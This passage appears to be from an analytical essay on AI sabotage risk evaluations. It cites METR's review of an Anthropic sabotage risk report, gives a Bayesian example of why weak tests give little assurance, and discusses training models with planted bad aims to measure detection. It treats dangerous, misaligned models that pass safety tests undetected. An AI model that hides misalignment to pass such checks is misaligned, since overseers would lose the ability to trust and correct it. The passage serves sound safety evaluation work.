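Limited capability is a good reason to consider today's models low-risk, but each more capable model weakens it. A department could correctly say that its summarising system is safe because it can't make payments, but that wouldn't help it decide whether to let the system make them. Developers are still tempted to extend such judgements to new models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its assessment of two Claude models to cover future models too, within a defined scope. The assessment can cover those models only if the scope ends before they become capable enough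 to invalidate the argument.

METR's doubt about the methods matters for a different reason. A reassuring result is worth something only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a worse one. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and it then passes a test that 95% of safe models pass. If dangerous models would also pass 80% of the time, the chance that this one is dangerous falls only to 8.6%:

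(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.086

If dangerous models would pass only 5% of the time, the probability that a model that passed is dangerous falls to about 0.6%. Repeating the weak test wouldn't help much if a dangerous model that passed once would pass again for the same reason.

Developers can try to measure how often a dangerous model would pass by deliberately training models to have bad aims and seeing how many their methods catch, much as an examiner plants errors in benefit files. Anthropic cites its experience with adversarially designed training, but concludes from it only that severe, undetected misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". As with planted errors, the method is limited because researchers can give a model only the kinds of bad aims they have thought of.
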